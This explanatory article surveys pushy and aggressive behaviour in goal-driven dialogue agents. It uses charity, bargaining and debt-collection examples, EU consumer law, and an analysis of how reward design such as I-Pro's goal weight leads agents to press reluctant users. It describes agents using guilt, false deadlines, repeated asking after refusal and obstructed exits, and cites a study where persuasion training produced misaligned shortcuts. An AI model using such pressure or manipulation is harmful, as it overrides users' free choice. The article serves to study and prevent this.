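# Aggressiveness and pushiness in conversational agents that pursue their own goals

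## Conversations in which the system and the user want different things

A conversational agent, also called a dialogue system, is a program that talks with people in ordinary language, by text or by voice. Most wait for a request and then try to carry it out, but a proactive agent leads the conversation toward a goal. The person may share that goal, but some agents exist to sell, bargain, collect debts, recruit donors or keep subscribers from leaving, and the people they talk to may change the subject, stall or say no. Pushiness and aggressiveness are bad ways of dealing with that resistance. A pushy agent presses the same goal more often, sooner or for longer than the person has shown they accept. An aggressive agent becomes hostile, or threatens, blames or belittles the person.

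*A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2023) draws on research on organizational behavior to define a proactive agent as one that can create or control a conversation by taking the initiative and anticipating the effects on itself or on the user. Much of the behavior the survey counts as proactive is harmless, such as asking a customer to clarify a vague question or volunteering a useful fact. Problems arise when the agent steers the conversation in a direction the user doesn't want.

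### Competing goals and unwilling users

Booking a table is the usual example of a collaborative conversation. The diner wants a table for four at seven, the system tries to supply one, and failures come from misunderstanding. Li, Qian and colleagues (2019) point out in *End-to-End Trainable Non-Collaborative Dialog System* that users in such tasks have clear intentions, so a system can sort what they type into a short list of expected requests. In bargaining and persuasion, by contrast, people make small talk, dodge questions, ask awkward ones of their own, and decide along the way how far to trust the other side.

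Researchers call these conversations non-collaborative. *Goal Awareness for Conversational AI* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial for the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, divides them into two groups. In the first, the user and the system have different goals. For example, a seller asks $275 for a used television and the buyer hopes to pay less than $200. Both would like a deal, but every dollar one gains is a dollar the other loses. In the second group, the user will not follow the system's lead, even if they share a goal. For example, a customer whose parcel is late might respond to each request for an order number with more complaints. The customer and the system share the goal of finding the parcel, but the customer isn't ready to take the steps needed to find it.

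It matters to anyone building such a system whom it serves when it steers a user back to the task. Steering an angry customer back to the order number serves the customer, while steering a reluctant donor back to the donation serves the charity. A user may also disagree with the system about both the outcome and whether to have the conversation. For example, a borrower in arrears may want a smaller payment than the lender wants and may not want to talk about it today.

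In either case, the tutorial says, a system should handle talk on and off the subject appropriately while "ultimately leading back to the system's goal". That description doesn't specify when the system should stop leading back. Li and colleagues give an example from charity fundraising, in which a user asks the system how it feels about war. They consider a bare request for a donation a poor answer, since people are more likely to quit when a system ignores their questions. They prefer a reply that calls war destructive and then mentions that a donation would help its child victims, which is better but still a request for money.

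### The standard tasks

Much of the research uses the same few tasks and the conversations that researchers collected for them, mostly from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

*Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) presents PersuasionForGood, a dataset of 1,017 conversations in which one worker tried to persuade another to donate part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. The persuaders received tips on strategy with sample sentences. The workers they tried to persuade, whose role the user would have if a program did the persuading, knew only that they would be talking about a charity. Afterwards each privately entered an amount to give. Any donation counted as success, and 54% of them gave something. Two details are relevant to pressure. Each participant had to complete at least ten turns, so someone who had decided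 against donating by the second turn still had eight to go. And when the researchers labeled the persuaders' strategies in 300 of the conversations, they used a single label, "emotion appeal", for telling stories, evoking empathy, and trying to arouse anger or guilt.

CraigslistBargain is about haggling. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, took real advertisements from the classified-ads site Craigslist and had pairs of workers bargain over them as buyer and seller, 6,682 times. Both saw the listing price, and the buyer also got a private target of 50, 70 or 90% of it. Success is the price. He and colleagues scored it on a straight line: with listing price *L*, buyer's target *t*, midpoint *m* = (*L* + *t*)/2 and final price *p*,

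buyer's score = (*m* − *p*) / (*m* − *t*)

and the seller's score is the same number with the sign reversed. In one of their conversations the television listed at $275, the buyer's target was $192, and the two settled on $225 with free delivery. The midpoint is $233.50, so the buyer scores about 0.2 and the seller about −0.2. (The free delivery counts for nothing.) When they trained programs on this score, a conversation that ended without a deal got −1, which is exactly what a buyer gets for paying the full listing price.

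For AntiScam, Li and colleagues collected 220 conversations in which one worker posed as an Amazon customer-service agent to get credit card details and another played the customer. The customers were told to talk normally until they decided that the caller was a scammer. They were then to withhold their own details, try to get the caller's, and if that failed, waste as much of the caller's time as they could. The system learns the customer's part, which reverses the usual roles and makes the user the scammer, played in the tests by 15 student volunteers. It is scored on how long the conversation lasts and how many of the scammer's details (name, address, phone number) it obtains. The full system kept the volunteers talking for an average of 14.9 turns, against 8.5 for a standard chat model. Few people would object to wasting a scammer's time, but scoring by length would also favor a system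 that kept an ordinary customer talking when they wanted to hang up.

The conflict is milder in target-guided chat. *Target-Guided Open-Domain Conversation* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes a chat program that receives a target word, such as "dance", and has to steer a casual conversation to it without the other person knowing the target. The program succeeds if either side says the word or a close relative of it within eight of the program's turns. It also has to keep the conversation smooth, which conflicts with the fastest approach of simply saying the word. To manage this conflict, the program follows a rule that each new keyword must be closer in meaning to the target than the one before. If the target is "dance", for example, the program may move from "basketball" to "party", but not to "sport".

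An ordinary chat program that did not know the target played the human in 500 simulated conversations. The best steering system reached the target in 75% of them, compared with 9.8% for the same ordinary program without steering. When crowdworkers took the human's place, the steering system reached the target in 76% of 50 test cases. Users have little reason to avoid the word "dance", but one of the published examples has McDonald's as its target, which makes it easier to see whose purpose the steering might serve and why it matters that users can't object to a target they don't know about.

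### How a current system gets its goal

Each CraigslistBargain conversation was between two people. A program that replaces one of them needs a dialogue policy, which decides what to do next. He et al. kept the policy separate from the component that writes the sentences. The policy picks a move, such as proposing $50, and the second component turns it into "The bike is brand new. Selling for just $50!"

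*Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the same division, with a large language model writing the replies. A small model reads the conversation so far and picks one of 11 bargaining strategies. The program then looks up a ready-made instruction for that strategy, which the large model follows in its reply.

In their setup, a user simulator, here a second language model, plays the user according to a written description of a role and a goal. In bargaining, it is a seller trying to keep the price up; in emotional support, it is a patient with a particular problem. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a language model as the seller, and in a language-teaching task it instructs the simulated student to forget the correct translation for the time being.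 It is unsettled whether simulated users behave enough like people. Deng (2026), in *Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational AI*, lists the reliability of simulated users with assigned personas among the questions that need more study.

A third language model judges how far the system has got toward its goal by answering a multiple-choice question as the conversation goes on. The researchers turn the answers into numbers, average several of them, and count the goal as complete when the average reaches a set threshold. A conversation that runs eight turns without success counts as a failure. The success rate and the average number of turns together measure what the field calls goal completion.

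Reaching a deal does not show how well a buyer bargained, so Deng, Zhang and colleagues measured how far the price had moved from the seller's target toward the buyer's. The television deal would score 0.6. No deal scores 0, the same as paying the seller's full price. Five years earlier, a paper by He and colleagues had also scored these two outcomes equally, though on a different scale. Under both measures, a buyer who walks away from a bad price scores no higher than one who gives in completely.

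A language model needs no special training to take on a goal like this. Deng, Zhang and colleagues note that developers train these models to follow instructions and that the resulting agents tend to go along with what the user wants. A business that deploys one can add its own instructions before the conversation starts, and the user normally doesn't see them. A lender, for example, might tell the model to get a payment date before the call ends. The model then has to satisfy both the business and the user.

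This conflict already occurs on a large scale in debt collection. Knibbs's *AI Is Taking Over the Most Cursed Job in the World* (2026), in *Wired*, describes a rush to automate collection calls. Futurism, drawing on that article, reports that one call-center startup, Altur, handles more than 2.5 million debt calls a month. Lenders also use AI to take borrowers' requests for more time or smaller payments, and staff review the cases where the terms are still too high, according to PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026). Sales agents, bots that handle subscription cancellations and companion apps can create the same conflict, because the operator may earn more when the user buys, stays or keeps talking.

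### Where the concern was named

Deng and colleagues raised the problem for the field in a single clause of their 2023 survey. Near the end, they call proactivity a double-edged sword and ask researchers to attend to three ethical matters: factual accuracy, morality and privacy. Under morality, after toxic language and social bias, they write that proactive systems also need to pay attention to "the aggressiveness issue" in non-collaborative conversations. They don't define aggressiveness or give an example, but they cite two 2022 papers, by Mishra and colleagues and by Samad and colleagues, on making persuasion systems more empathetic (and, in the first, more polite).

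Those citations suggest that the survey's warning was about how the system itself treats a user it is trying to persuade. The tutorial makes this less clear, because Deng and colleagues repeat the warning there almost word for word but put it under the heading of safety and cite different work. One of the new references is Kim and colleagues' work on ProsocialDialog, a collection of conversations in which the *user* says something offensive or dangerous and the system has to respond well. Getting a system to stay calm with an abusive user is a different problem from getting it to stop asking a reluctant one for money, and a designer could solve either without solving the other.

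Later work from the same group takes a broader view of proactive agents but does not settle what counts as aggressive. *Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational Agents* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2024) lists adaptivity and civility alongside intelligence as qualities a proactive agent should have. *Proactive conversational AI* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), an enlarged survey, still counts ethics and evaluation among the challenges that need more research. Deng's 2026 statement lists factual errors and toxic or disruptive content as failures of civility, which would not cover a polite, accurate agent that makes the same request for the fifth time.

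## Deciding when persuasion has become improper pressure

As a starting rule, an agent may offer new, relevant reasons or better terms while the user is still considering the matter, but should stop once the user has clearly refused. This is a better test than tone, because an agent can be perfectly polite and still press too hard. The rule covers most pushiness, but not insults, tricks or threats, which can be improper the first time an agent uses them.

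### One test for each kind of influence

A shop's chat agent might try to sell a $90 warranty to someone who has just bought a washing machine. The agent explains that the warranty covers the motor, which costs $200 to replace, and drops the price to $75 when the customer hesitates. This is firm persuasion. The test is whether each message gives the customer new, true information that bears on the decision. An ultimatum is harder to classify. If the agent truthfully says that $75 is the best price and is only available at checkout, the customer has learned something useful, even if the deadline is unwelcome. If the shop charges $75 all year, the agent is tricking the customer with a false deadline.

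Whether a request is pushy depends on whether the customer has already answered it. If they said no and nothing relevant has changed, asking again is pushy, even in different words. "Maybe later" is harder to judge, because the customer has allowed another attempt without saying when. It seems reasonable to ask once more at the end of the chat, but not two messages later.

A test for aggressiveness is whether the message still attacks the person once the request is removed. "Only a fool would leave a $900 machine unprotected" is an insult even without the warranty offer. Debt collection messages are harder to judge because a borrower may need to know something unpleasant, such as "You have missed three payments." Adding "because you don't take your debts seriously" blames the borrower, and the collector has no way of knowing whether the accusation is true.

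The test for manipulation is whether a tactic would still work if the customer could see what the agent was doing and why. Quoting the price of a motor would still work, but waiting to make the offer until the customer sounds tired probably would not. Emotional appeals are harder to judge, since a true story about a flooded kitchen openly plays on fear but is also informative. A tactic that depends on concealment is almost certainly manipulative, but an open one is not necessarily acceptable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which explain the bans in the EU's main AI law, point out that people may notice an attempt to influence them and still be unable to resist it.

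Coercion depends on whether refusing leaves the customer worse off than if the agent had never asked, with no acceptable way out. It does if the shop threatens to cancel delivery of the machine, but not if the shop merely withdraws the $75 offer, which the customer had no right to. A lender's warning that it will sue over an unpaid debt is hard to classify. The borrower has no attractive alternative, but the lender has a right to go to court and the borrower is better off knowing. Much depends on whether the lender can sue and intends to.

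### Two meanings of "aggressive"

Researchers use "aggressive" for both hostile wording and abrupt steering. In the 2023 survey that raised the concern, the word seems to mean something close to hostility. In their 2024 paper on human-centered agents, Deng and colleagues also use it for pace. They liken sudden changes of topic to aggressive sales tactics and label target-guided dialogue "favour aggressiveness".

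An agent can steer a conversation badly without being rude, or the reverse. If a user says that their dog has died, and the agent replies that it is very sorry and asks whether they have tried the new pizza menu, the reply is polite but the change of subject is jarring. A bargaining agent that calls the buyer a cheapskate is rude, but it may never have left the subject of price. A filter for insults would miss the first problem, and a measure of how smoothly topics follow one another might miss the second. When a developer reports that a system has become less aggressive, the reader needs to know which problem the developer measured.

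### Timing and boundaries

Deng and colleagues separate these problems by judging proactive agents on three dimensions. Intelligence is the ability to anticipate how a task will develop and plan toward the goal. Adaptivity covers whether the agent is patient, responds to the user's present state and needs, accounts for its own limitations, and times and paces its interventions well. Civility is the ability to recognize and respect physical, mental and social boundaries set by the user, the task or general ethical standards.

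This gives a designer two separate reasons to object to a fifth polite request for money. It is badly paced, which is a failure of adaptivity, and it crosses a boundary that the user set by refusing, which is a failure of civility even though none of the words are rude. (The automatic scores that the paper proposes for civility mostly look for offensive language, so they would probably miss it.)

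Rating each dimension high or low produces eight types of agent. A "Sage" is high on all three. Deng and colleagues class ordinary negotiation systems as "Opponents", with high intelligence and adaptivity but low civility, reasoning that the usual research task rewards a system for maximizing one side's profit without restricting its strategies. An Opponent can plan well and respond closely to what the user says, and may use both abilities to get past the user's limits.

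Deng and colleagues class target-guided systems as "Cosseters", which rate high on intelligence but low on adaptivity and civility. The name suggests pampering, and they compare the type to a helicopter parent who monitors and controls too much. Adaptivity is low because the task rewards reaching the target quickly. Civility is low because nothing restricts the choice of target, which could be a harmful topic or a product that only the seller cares about. Their other example of a Cosseter is a recommender that keeps asking users about their preferences until the questions feel invasive.

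These labels describe what the research tasks permit. Deng and colleagues did not base them on seeing negotiation systems insult people, and a particular bargaining agent may behave very well. The labels are useful because they place the fault in the task the system is given. A designer who wants a Sage has to change what counts as success, and Deng and colleagues sketch how. In negotiation, they would rule out strategies that might humiliate or provoke the other party. In target-guided recommendation, the system would choose among promoted items according to what the user likes, and would have to keep the user satisfied and change topics smoothly as well as reach the target. The negotiation remedy is incomplete, because a system could follow it and still keep repeating its request politely.

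### A list of tactics taken from the wrong side

Deng and colleagues name three negotiation tactics that can be intrusive and disrespectful when used inappropriately: contesting, which they explain as attacking the opponent's stance; empowerment, or stressing personal preferences to counter a claim; and self-pity, which evokes guilt. They take these tactics from *RESPER* (Dutt, Sinha and colleagues, 2021), which presents them as ways to *resist* persuasion.

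Dutt and colleagues labeled conversations from the charity and Craigslist datasets. In the charity conversations, they labeled only what the person being asked for money said. The labels cover ordinary things for a reluctant donor to say, such as "My money probably won't go to the right place" (contesting) and "I have my own children" (self-pity). Refusing without a reason, as in "Not today", is one form of empowerment. A designer who used the list to define misconduct in a charity system would be watching for the user's refusals and would learn nothing about the fundraiser's tactics.

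The criticism is weaker for bargaining, where each side is both persuading and resisting. Dutt and colleagues labeled buyers and sellers alike, and a system that learns from those conversations could pick up the tactics in either role. But buyers used the more personal tactics far more often. Self-pity made up 4.7% of the labels on buyers' messages and 0.3% on sellers' messages. Attacks on the other party or doubts about the item made up 7.6% and 0.4%, though this category includes fair questions, such as whether a pair of jeans is new or someone's old ones. Sellers often used counterarguments, for example that a car is old but has low mileage and a clean title, and firm persuasion allows relevant reasons like these.

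The same tactic can therefore be proper or improper, depending on who uses it, against whom, and whether what they say is true. A buyer who pleads that they only have $130 this month is protecting their own money. When a program makes this plea for someone, it is true only if that person has that limit. When a business pleads hardship to a customer, European law treats the plea as unfair in all circumstances.

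### What EU law prohibits

That rule appears in the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which governs how businesses treat consumers before, during and after a sale. Under Article 8, a commercial practice is aggressive if it meets two conditions. First, it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct, or is likely to. Second, this causes the consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, or is likely to. The decision can be whether to buy, pay, keep a product or exercise a right under a contract.

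The Directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without physical force, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. To decide whether a business has used harassment, coercion or undue influence, Article 9 directs attention to five matters:

- the timing, location, nature or persistence of the practice
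- threatening or abusive language or behavior
- exploitation of a misfortune that the business knows about and that is grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment
- onerous or disproportionate barriers, beyond those in the contract, to a consumer who wants to cancel, switch or use another contractual right
- threats of action that the business cannot legally take.

Only one of the five factors is mainly about hostile language, so a courteous agent can still be aggressive in the legal sense. Courts normally consider how a practice would affect a reasonably well-informed, observant and cautious consumer. But if a business could foresee that the practice would sway only people who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, they consider its effect on an average member of that group.

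An annex lists practices that are always unfair, whatever their effect in a particular case. They include telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy, inventing a deadline to rush a decision, and making persistent and unwanted solicitations "by telephone, fax, e-mail or other remote media". The ban on persistent solicitation has an exception for enforcing a contractual obligation, to the extent that national law justifies it. A debt collector's agent can therefore repeat itself more than a sales agent can, but it still can't threaten action the lender can't legally take.

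These rules may soon move to a new law. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Directive but keep its definition of aggressive practices, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The Act would also ban dark patterns, which are online designs that deceive or manipulate consumers. One example in Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) is shaming consumers for choices that don't benefit the business. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to consider the proposal.

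The AI Act covers more situations, but its conditions are much harder to meet. Article 5(1)(a) applies to anyone, in commercial settings or elsewhere, and the European Commission breaks it into four conditions. Someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must be intended to seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, so that the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

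The word "purposefully" is misleading here, because the ban can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, or because human raters favor answers that use them. A provider has a better defense if the behavior is incidental and the provider took suitable precautions. Another ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, which could matter for agents that collect debts from poor people. It also requires significant harm.

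That requirement excludes most everyday pressure. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission would consider its severity, duration and reversibility, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual must be significant, so pressuring a million people into losing $10 each would not obviously qualify. Consumer law has no such threshold. Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a company. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any action under the bans a year after they took effect in February 2025.

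An agent that only asks for charitable donations probably falls outside the Directive, which covers the promotion, sale or supply of products, because a donor buys nothing. The AI Act does apply to it, but a small donation is unlikely to count as significant harm to the donor. A fundraising agent could therefore be very pushy without clearly breaking either law, so its designer needs a stricter standard than the law.

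### Common forms of pressure

The table applies the tests to eight forms of pressure. The articles and annex points in the last column are from the 2005 Directive.

| Form | Example | When it is improper | Closest EU consumer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated asking | Making the same offer after "no thanks" | Pushy after a clear refusal, or whenever the repeat adds no new reason or better offer | Persistence (Art. 9(a)); persistent unwanted solicitation (Annex I, point 26) |
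| Abrupt steering | Answering news of a bereavement with a menu | Pushy when it ignores what the user has just said | Timing (Art. 9(a)), in serious cases |
| Guilt | "A child will go hungry because you said no" | Manipulative when it exaggerates the user's responsibility; aggressive when it blames them | Pleas about the trader's livelihood (Annex I, point 30); shaming, in the proposed Digital Fairness Act |
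| False urgency | "Tonight only", for a permanent price | Manipulative from the first use | False time limits (Annex I, point 7) |
| Belittling | "Most people understand this the first time" | Aggressive from the first use | Abusive language (Art. 9(b)) |
| Threat | "We'll tell your employer about the debt" | Aggressive; coercive if it leaves no acceptable alternative | Threatening language and unlawful threats (Art. 9(b) and (e)) |
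| Obstruction of exit | Answering each request to cancel with another question | Pushy at first; coercive if the user cannot get out without a serious loss | Barriers to using contractual rights (Art. 9(d)) |
| False claims | A program that says it gave $20 itself | Manipulative from the first use | Misleading actions (Art. 6) |

Guilt is the hardest of these to judge consistently. A true account of a hungry child may make a reader feel guilty even though it contains no accusation. Annotators who put every emotional appeal under one label, as Wang and colleagues did with the charity conversations, can't separate that account from a reproach. It helps to check whether the sentence contains a claim about the user. "Some children in this district start school without breakfast" is only about the children, but "You are letting them go without" is a claim about the user that is almost certainly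 false.

### Three refusals in a charity chat

Suppose a charity that pays for school breakfasts runs a chat agent on its website. Dana, who subscribes to its newsletter, opens the chat to change her email address. The agent asks whether she would like to give $10 a month, and she says money is tight and she can't at the moment.

One possible reply is "Thanks for telling me. One-off gifts start at $2 if that's ever easier. What's your new address?" This is acceptable because it makes a different offer that responds to her reason, then moves straight on to what she came for without waiting for a yes. "It's only 33 cents a day. Shall I set it up?" is mildly pushy. The arithmetic is right, but it is the same $10 she has just said she can't afford. A third reply, "Imagine how tight things are for a six-year-old with no breakfast", is improper because it uses what she disclosed to reproach her.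 If the charity were a shop, a court could consider whether it had exploited a known misfortune, but one tight month probably isn't grave enough to impair anyone's judgment.

Suppose the agent gave the acceptable reply and Dana now writes, "No, I don't want to donate." This is a clear refusal, and it covers the $2 gift too. "Understood, I won't bring it up again" is the right answer, as long as the system keeps to it. "May I ask what's putting you off?" is borderline. Charities have good reasons to want to know, and the question doesn't ask for money. But it makes Dana defend her decision, and her answer would give the agent material for another appeal. The question would be acceptable in an optional survey whose answers the agent couldn't use to ask again.

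The agent might instead tell her that a sponsor is doubling every gift until midnight. If the sponsor exists, this information is new and relevant. Mentioning it in the opening message would have been firm persuasion, but mentioning it after a clear refusal is pushy. If there is no sponsor, the claim is manipulative whenever the agent makes it. A judge who sees only the transcript can't tell whether the sponsor exists, so anyone testing such a system has to check its factual claims against the operator's records.

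Suppose the agent does mention the sponsor. Dana replies, "Please stop. I only want to change my address." The acceptable response is to apologize briefly and change the address. One improper response would be, "I'm sorry, I just care so much about these children, and it hurts when people walk away." This contains no request or rude word, so neither an insult filter nor a count of the agent's requests would catch it. But it still tries to make Dana feel guilty, and it relies on feelings that the charity has no good reason to attribute to its program.

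When the agent tells Dana, "I can change your address as soon as you've completed the donation form", it obstructs her exit. This isn't quite coercion, because she can close the window and lose only a newsletter. The same sentence would be coercive if she had come to claim breakfast vouchers for her own children, so a tester needs to know what the user stands to lose as well as what the agent wrote.

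### Is hard bargaining different?

Someone might object that this line is too soft for a negotiation between adults. People who haggle expect low offers, feigned reluctance and some drama, and many enjoy it. A buyer's agent would be useless if it gave up the first time a seller said "too low". The law also allows some tough bargaining. The Directive protects consumers from businesses and doesn't cover dealings between traders, and it doesn't prohibit incentives that don't impair an informed decision.

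When someone haggling says "too low", they are usually inviting another offer, and an agent may make as many new offers as they will listen to. But people who agree to haggle over price haven't agreed to insults, invented rival buyers or a chat they can't leave. Many users, such as a customer who opened a chat about a late parcel, haven't agreed to haggle at all. An agent also has an advantage over a human haggler, because fatigue and embarrassment limit how long a person will keep pressing but don't affect a program.

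Bluffing remains a hard case. A human seller who would take $200 often says "I can't go below $225", and experienced buyers don't take this literally. If a shop's agent says the same to a consumer, it makes a false statement about its price, and the consumer may reasonably believe that a computer is reporting a fixed rule. The agent could truthfully say "My offer is $225", which is just as firm.

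### Does a good cause excuse pressure?

A good cause can seem to justify an exception. If $10 buys a week of breakfasts, a child's gain seems far greater than Dana's irritation, which suggests that a fundraiser should not stop at the first refusal. There are credible precedents for such exceptions. Deng and colleagues accept that respect for boundaries may matter less in some emergencies, citing a user study in which concern for physical safety could outweigh concern for privacy. The European Commission says the AI Act's ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to health lasts.

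In the smoking case, however, the pressure benefits the person under it, as it does when an agent keeps warning someone to leave a flooding house. The pressure on Dana would benefit someone else. The smoking example also shows only that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm. The Commission's own account of persuasion requires openness and free choice, and hidden techniques don't fit that account well. Its example of a language course is better because learners know that the course uses subliminal techniques and choose it anyway. Similarly, a user who asks an agent to nag them until they have done their exercises has authorized the nagging and can withdraw that permission.

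An exception for good causes would also be very hard to limit. Nearly every fundraiser believes in the cause, and so do many salespeople, so the exception would apply most readily to whoever was most convinced. The donor should decide whether to give the money to this charity, give it to another one, or spend it on rent. A good cause can justify asking and telling people true things they would rather not hear. It does not justify bringing up the children's needs again after Dana has said no, because that gives Dana no new information.

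## How training toward a goal teaches a system to push

An agent that raises money for a charity can learn to keep asking someone who has refused, even though few charities would tell it to. This can happen if training rewards it for donations and gives it little or no penalty for annoying people.

### Why asking again pays

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The program holds hundreds of practice conversations, and a scoring rule gives each one a number, called the reward. Training then makes moves that led to high rewards more likely and those that led to low rewards less likely. The program can learn to use guilt or persistence without anyone suggesting either tactic. If donations follow appeals to guilt slightly more often than they follow other messages, the program will make more of those appeals.

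Suppose a fundraising agent gets +1 for a donation, −1 for a conversation that ends without one, and −0.1 for each extra turn. If it gives up when Dana says no, it gets −1. If it asks once more, it pays 0.1 for the turn and has a probability *p* of getting +1 instead of −1. Its expected reward is

*p* − (1 − *p*) − 0.1 = 2*p* − 1.1

which is better than −1 whenever *p* is above 0.05. Asking again therefore pays if it works more than one time in 20, and the same calculation applies after the next refusal. Dana's annoyance does not appear in it, and a bonus for politeness would not put it there. If the designer took off another 0.5 for each request after a refusal, asking again would pay only if it worked more than 30% of the time.

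Anything that raises *p*, whether a better reason or an invented deadline, also raises the expected reward. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) gives direct evidence of this. The researchers trained a language model to persuade a listener and rewarded it only for how far the listener's belief moved. The model found effective shortcuts that the researchers class as misaligned, and training could also make it worse at detecting fabricated claims. Telling the model about acceptable strategies, or training it on clean examples first, gave only brittle protection.

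### I-Pro, the clearest formal case

*Interacting with Non-Cooperative User* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes I-Pro, a program that steers a conversation about films from a starting topic, such as the actor Andy Lau, to a goal topic, such as the film *Raging Fire*. I-Pro learns to represent the conflict between the goal and the user as a single number. The program is old by the standards of the field, and it works only with topics and leaves the sentences to other software. It therefore can't insult or threaten anyone and can apply pressure only by steering, but every part of its mechanism can be inspected.

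At each turn, I-Pro chooses among the topics directly linked to the last one mentioned, in a network of 7,477 film topics. It estimates how far each candidate is from the goal and how much the user would like it, then ranks the candidates on both counts, with the highest number for the best. The score of a topic is

score = *gw* × closeness rank + (1 − *gw*) × preference rank

and the program brings up the topic with the highest score. The goal weight, *gw*, sets how much the goal counts against the user's taste. A small neural network recalculates it at every turn from four inputs:

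- the number of turns so far
- the distance from the current topic to the goal
- the user's estimated satisfaction, based on the topics the user has mentioned
- the record of when the user has cooperated and when they have gone off topic.

After training, the weight was very low in the first few turns and rose as the conversation went on, much as a salesperson chats about a customer's interests before making a pitch. It also rose as the goal came closer, when the user seemed satisfied, and when the user had been cooperative. As a result, the system steers satisfied, cooperative users harder.

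In one example, the actress Jacklyn Wu is closer to the goal than the film *Almost a Love Story*, but the user may prefer the film. Suppose a third topic falls between them in both closeness to the goal and appeal to the user.

| Topic | Closeness rank | Preference rank | Score at *gw* = 0.37 | Score at *gw* = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacklyn Wu | 3 | 1 | 1.74 | **2.02** |
| Third topic | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
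| *Almost a Love Story* | 1 | 3 | **2.26** | 1.98 |

At 0.37 the program picks the user's favorite, and at 0.51 it picks the topic nearest the goal. The choice switches at exactly 0.5, where all three topics tie, so the compromise topic never wins outright. Ranks also don't show how strongly the user feels, so the scores would be the same whether the user mildly preferred the film to the actress or couldn't stand her.

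The two weights in the table are averages from Lei and colleagues' tests. The weight was 0.37 with the least tolerant simulated users and 0.51 with the most tolerant, which means the system pushes harder on users who tolerate it.

### How the simulated users and the reward produce this

Each simulated user likes some topics more than others, and its satisfaction is its average liking for everything that either side has brought up. While satisfaction is above 0.5, the user goes along with the program's topic. At 0.5 or below, it starts raising its own topics, which may lead away from the goal, and at 0.4 or below, it quits. Lei and colleagues divide both thresholds by a tolerance value to create different kinds of user. A user with a tolerance of 0.8 starts raising its own topics at 0.625 and quits at 0.5. With a tolerance of 1.2, those thresholds fall to about 0.42 and 0.33, so the program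 can displease the user much more before it changes the topic or quits.

The program gains 20 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 if the user quits or if it has not reached the goal after 20 turns. Its score also changes slightly when it moves closer to the goal or further away. The program also gains or loses 100 times any change in the user's satisfaction, so it loses one point when satisfaction falls by 0.01.

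I-Pro does penalize displeasure, but reaching the goal earns 30 points more than running out of time. Leaving aside the discount that makes later rewards count for less, the program could let satisfaction fall by almost 0.3 to reach the goal and still score higher than if it ran out of time. A user of medium tolerance would then drop from 0.7 to 0.41, just above the point of quitting. The penalty is the same whether the user quits or time runs out. Near the turn limit, if a safe topic would mean missing the goal anyway, the program therefore loses little by choosing a topic that may drive the user away.

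Lei and colleagues compared I-Pro with simpler policies on a mixture of users.

| Policy | Goal completion | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the topic nearest the goal | 57.0 | 53.5 |
| I-Pro | 29.7 | 59.3 |
| Always choose the user's favorite | 1.2 | 62.1 |
| Choose at random | 1.3 | 52.9 |

Goal completion gives more credit for faster successes, so a conversation that reaches the goal on turn 20 counts as about two-thirds of a success. The figures overstate typical performance because each is an average over only the best of 100 test runs. Even so, the trade-off is large. I-Pro achieves a little over half the goal completion of the most direct policy, but closes about two-thirds of the satisfaction gap between the two extremes. Users are about as satisfied when the agent heads straight for the goal as when it chooses topics at random, so in this setting they mostly lose the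 more enjoyable conversation they could have had.

I-Pro's users become less satisfied as their tolerance rises, but this is almost no evidence of pushing. Their satisfaction falls by 4.6 points, from 61.9 at a tolerance of 0.8 to 57.3 at 1.2. It falls by the same amount under the random policy, which doesn't steer at all, and by 4.3 points under the policy that always picks the user's favorite. Lei and colleagues explain that intolerant users tend to quit while their satisfaction is still fairly high. These users also bring up more topics that they like, which raises the average. The goal weight is better evidence of pushing.

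The evidence from the goal weight is also limited, because the tests can't have followed the published formula exactly. Under that formula, the least tolerant users, with a tolerance of 0.4, should quit whenever satisfaction is 1.0 or lower. The simulator uses the same preference values as probabilities, so satisfaction can't exceed 1 and these users should all quit immediately. Yet I-Pro scored 15.8 for goal completion with them. Between tolerances of 0.8 and 1.2, where the thresholds make sense, the average weight rises only from 0.45 to 0.50. In the example above, that is the difference between choosing the user's favorite film and a three-way tie. The direction of the effect is clear and fits the reward, but its size is uncertain.

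### What later systems reward

Later systems use large language models to write full sentences, which gives them many more ways to apply pressure. Four of these systems show what researchers chose to reward.

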